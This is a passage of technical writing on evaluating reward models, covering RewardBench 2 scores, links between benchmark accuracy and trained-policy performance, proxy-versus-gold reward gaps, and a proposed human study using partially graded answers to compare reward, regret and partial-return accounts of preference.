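RewardBench 2 scores reward models instead of chat models. Each of its 1,865 prompts tests factual accuracy, precise instruction-following, mathematics, safety, relevance or the handling of questions with several correct answers. In most categories, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so they are less likely to be in a model's training data.

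The best overall score in the 2025 paper was 84.1%. Some categories were already close to their limit, with top scores of 98.4% for relevance and 96.9% for safety. The best score for precise instruction-following was only 66.3%, but that category has 160 prompts, so the margin of error is about 7 points. The overall score weights the six categories equally, so getting 16 more of those prompts right would raise it by 1.7 points. The overall average can hide saturation in individual categories, so anyone using the benchmark in late 2026 should check the latest scores for each one.

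*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that a good reward-model benchmark should predict how well the trained policy performs. RewardBench 2 does this well for best-of-N sampling, where the reward model picks the best of several finished answers. For RLHF, Malik and colleagues found its scores helpful, but the top-scoring reward model did not necessarily produce the best policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy performance, and warns that accuracy may not fully reflect over-optimisation.

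A more direct test is to train a policy against each reward model and compare its proxy and gold scores, but the gap between these scores is a poor overall measure. In the DRRO experiment by Wang and colleagues, GRPO had a wider gap than PPO at its peak but reached a higher gold score. The gap also depends on the scales of the proxy and gold reward models.

This test is hard to apply to direct losses. Their implicit reward, averaged over the model's own answers, equals β times the KL, so it rises as the model drifts, whether or not quality improves. Plotting gold score against KL is therefore a better way to compare direct losses with reward-model training.

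### A human study on partial answers

The simulated judges can show what happens if labels follow reward or regret, but finding out which account describes people requires a study of human judges. Comparing complete answers to the same prompt can't distinguish the original reward and regret accounts, so this study uses partial answers.

The delivery game of Knox and colleagues is a useful template. Subjects were trained before making their choices and took a comprehension test afterwards. For text, subjects could grade unfinished solutions to short logic problems, with some marks for intermediate results and others for the final answer. The writer of each solution has limited space and can't delete anything, so a bad step can make some marks impossible to earn.

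The researchers show the subjects all the numbers in the next table. "Best possible total" assumes that an expert finishes the answer, and "likely total" assumes that the original writer does.

| Partial answer | Best total at the start | Marks so far | Best possible total | Likely total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
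| E | 8 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| F | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

The researchers would use many pairs like A and B, C and D, and E and F. If one mark counts as one unit in the logistic function, a judge who follows partial return prefers A to B with probability 0.88. A judge who follows regret prefers B with probability 0.95, because A falls 4 marks short of the best total and B falls 1 short.

A preference for B would not show that a judge follows regret, because the judge might be comparing the best possible totals instead. A choice between C and D distinguishes the two explanations. C has the higher possible total, so a judge who compares these totals picks C with probability 0.88. C's regret is 3 and D's is 0, so a judge who follows regret picks D with probability 0.95. Partial return predicts an even split.

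E and F test which definition of regret fits better. An expert could get full marks from either, so Knox and colleagues' definition predicts an even split. Ignoring the KL penalty, RePO's definition gives E a regret of 1 and F a regret of 4, and predicts that judges will choose E 95% of the time. A judge who just guesses the final mark would also choose E, so a preference for E supports RePO's definition only if the judges also prefer D to C.

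Showing the totals removes most of the guesswork, but subjects could also infer from them which quantities to use. A separate group should therefore judge ordinary unfinished essays and explanations without marks. An expert panel that never sees these subjects' choices should estimate the same quantities for each text. To test which account best predicts the choices, the researchers should fit each account's scale to some subjects and test it on others, since one person's choices tend to follow a similar pattern.

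For the same reason, recruiting many people is better than asking each person many questions. If the correlation between one person's choices is 0.1, then 2,000 choices from 50 people are equivalent to about 410 independent ones, and the margin of error for an even split is 4.9 points. The same number from 200 people is equivalent to about 1,050, with a margin of 3.0 points.

Knox and colleagues let subjects answer "same" or "can't tell" and excluded the "can't tell" responses. A benchmark using text should report how often subjects give each answer. If many people can't tell which unfinished essay is better, a loss based on the assumption that they can estimate regret has a problem, even if it fits the remaining labels well. The comprehension test should include pairs in which one answer is better under every account of preference, and the researchers should fix the rule for excluding subjects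 before seeing any results.
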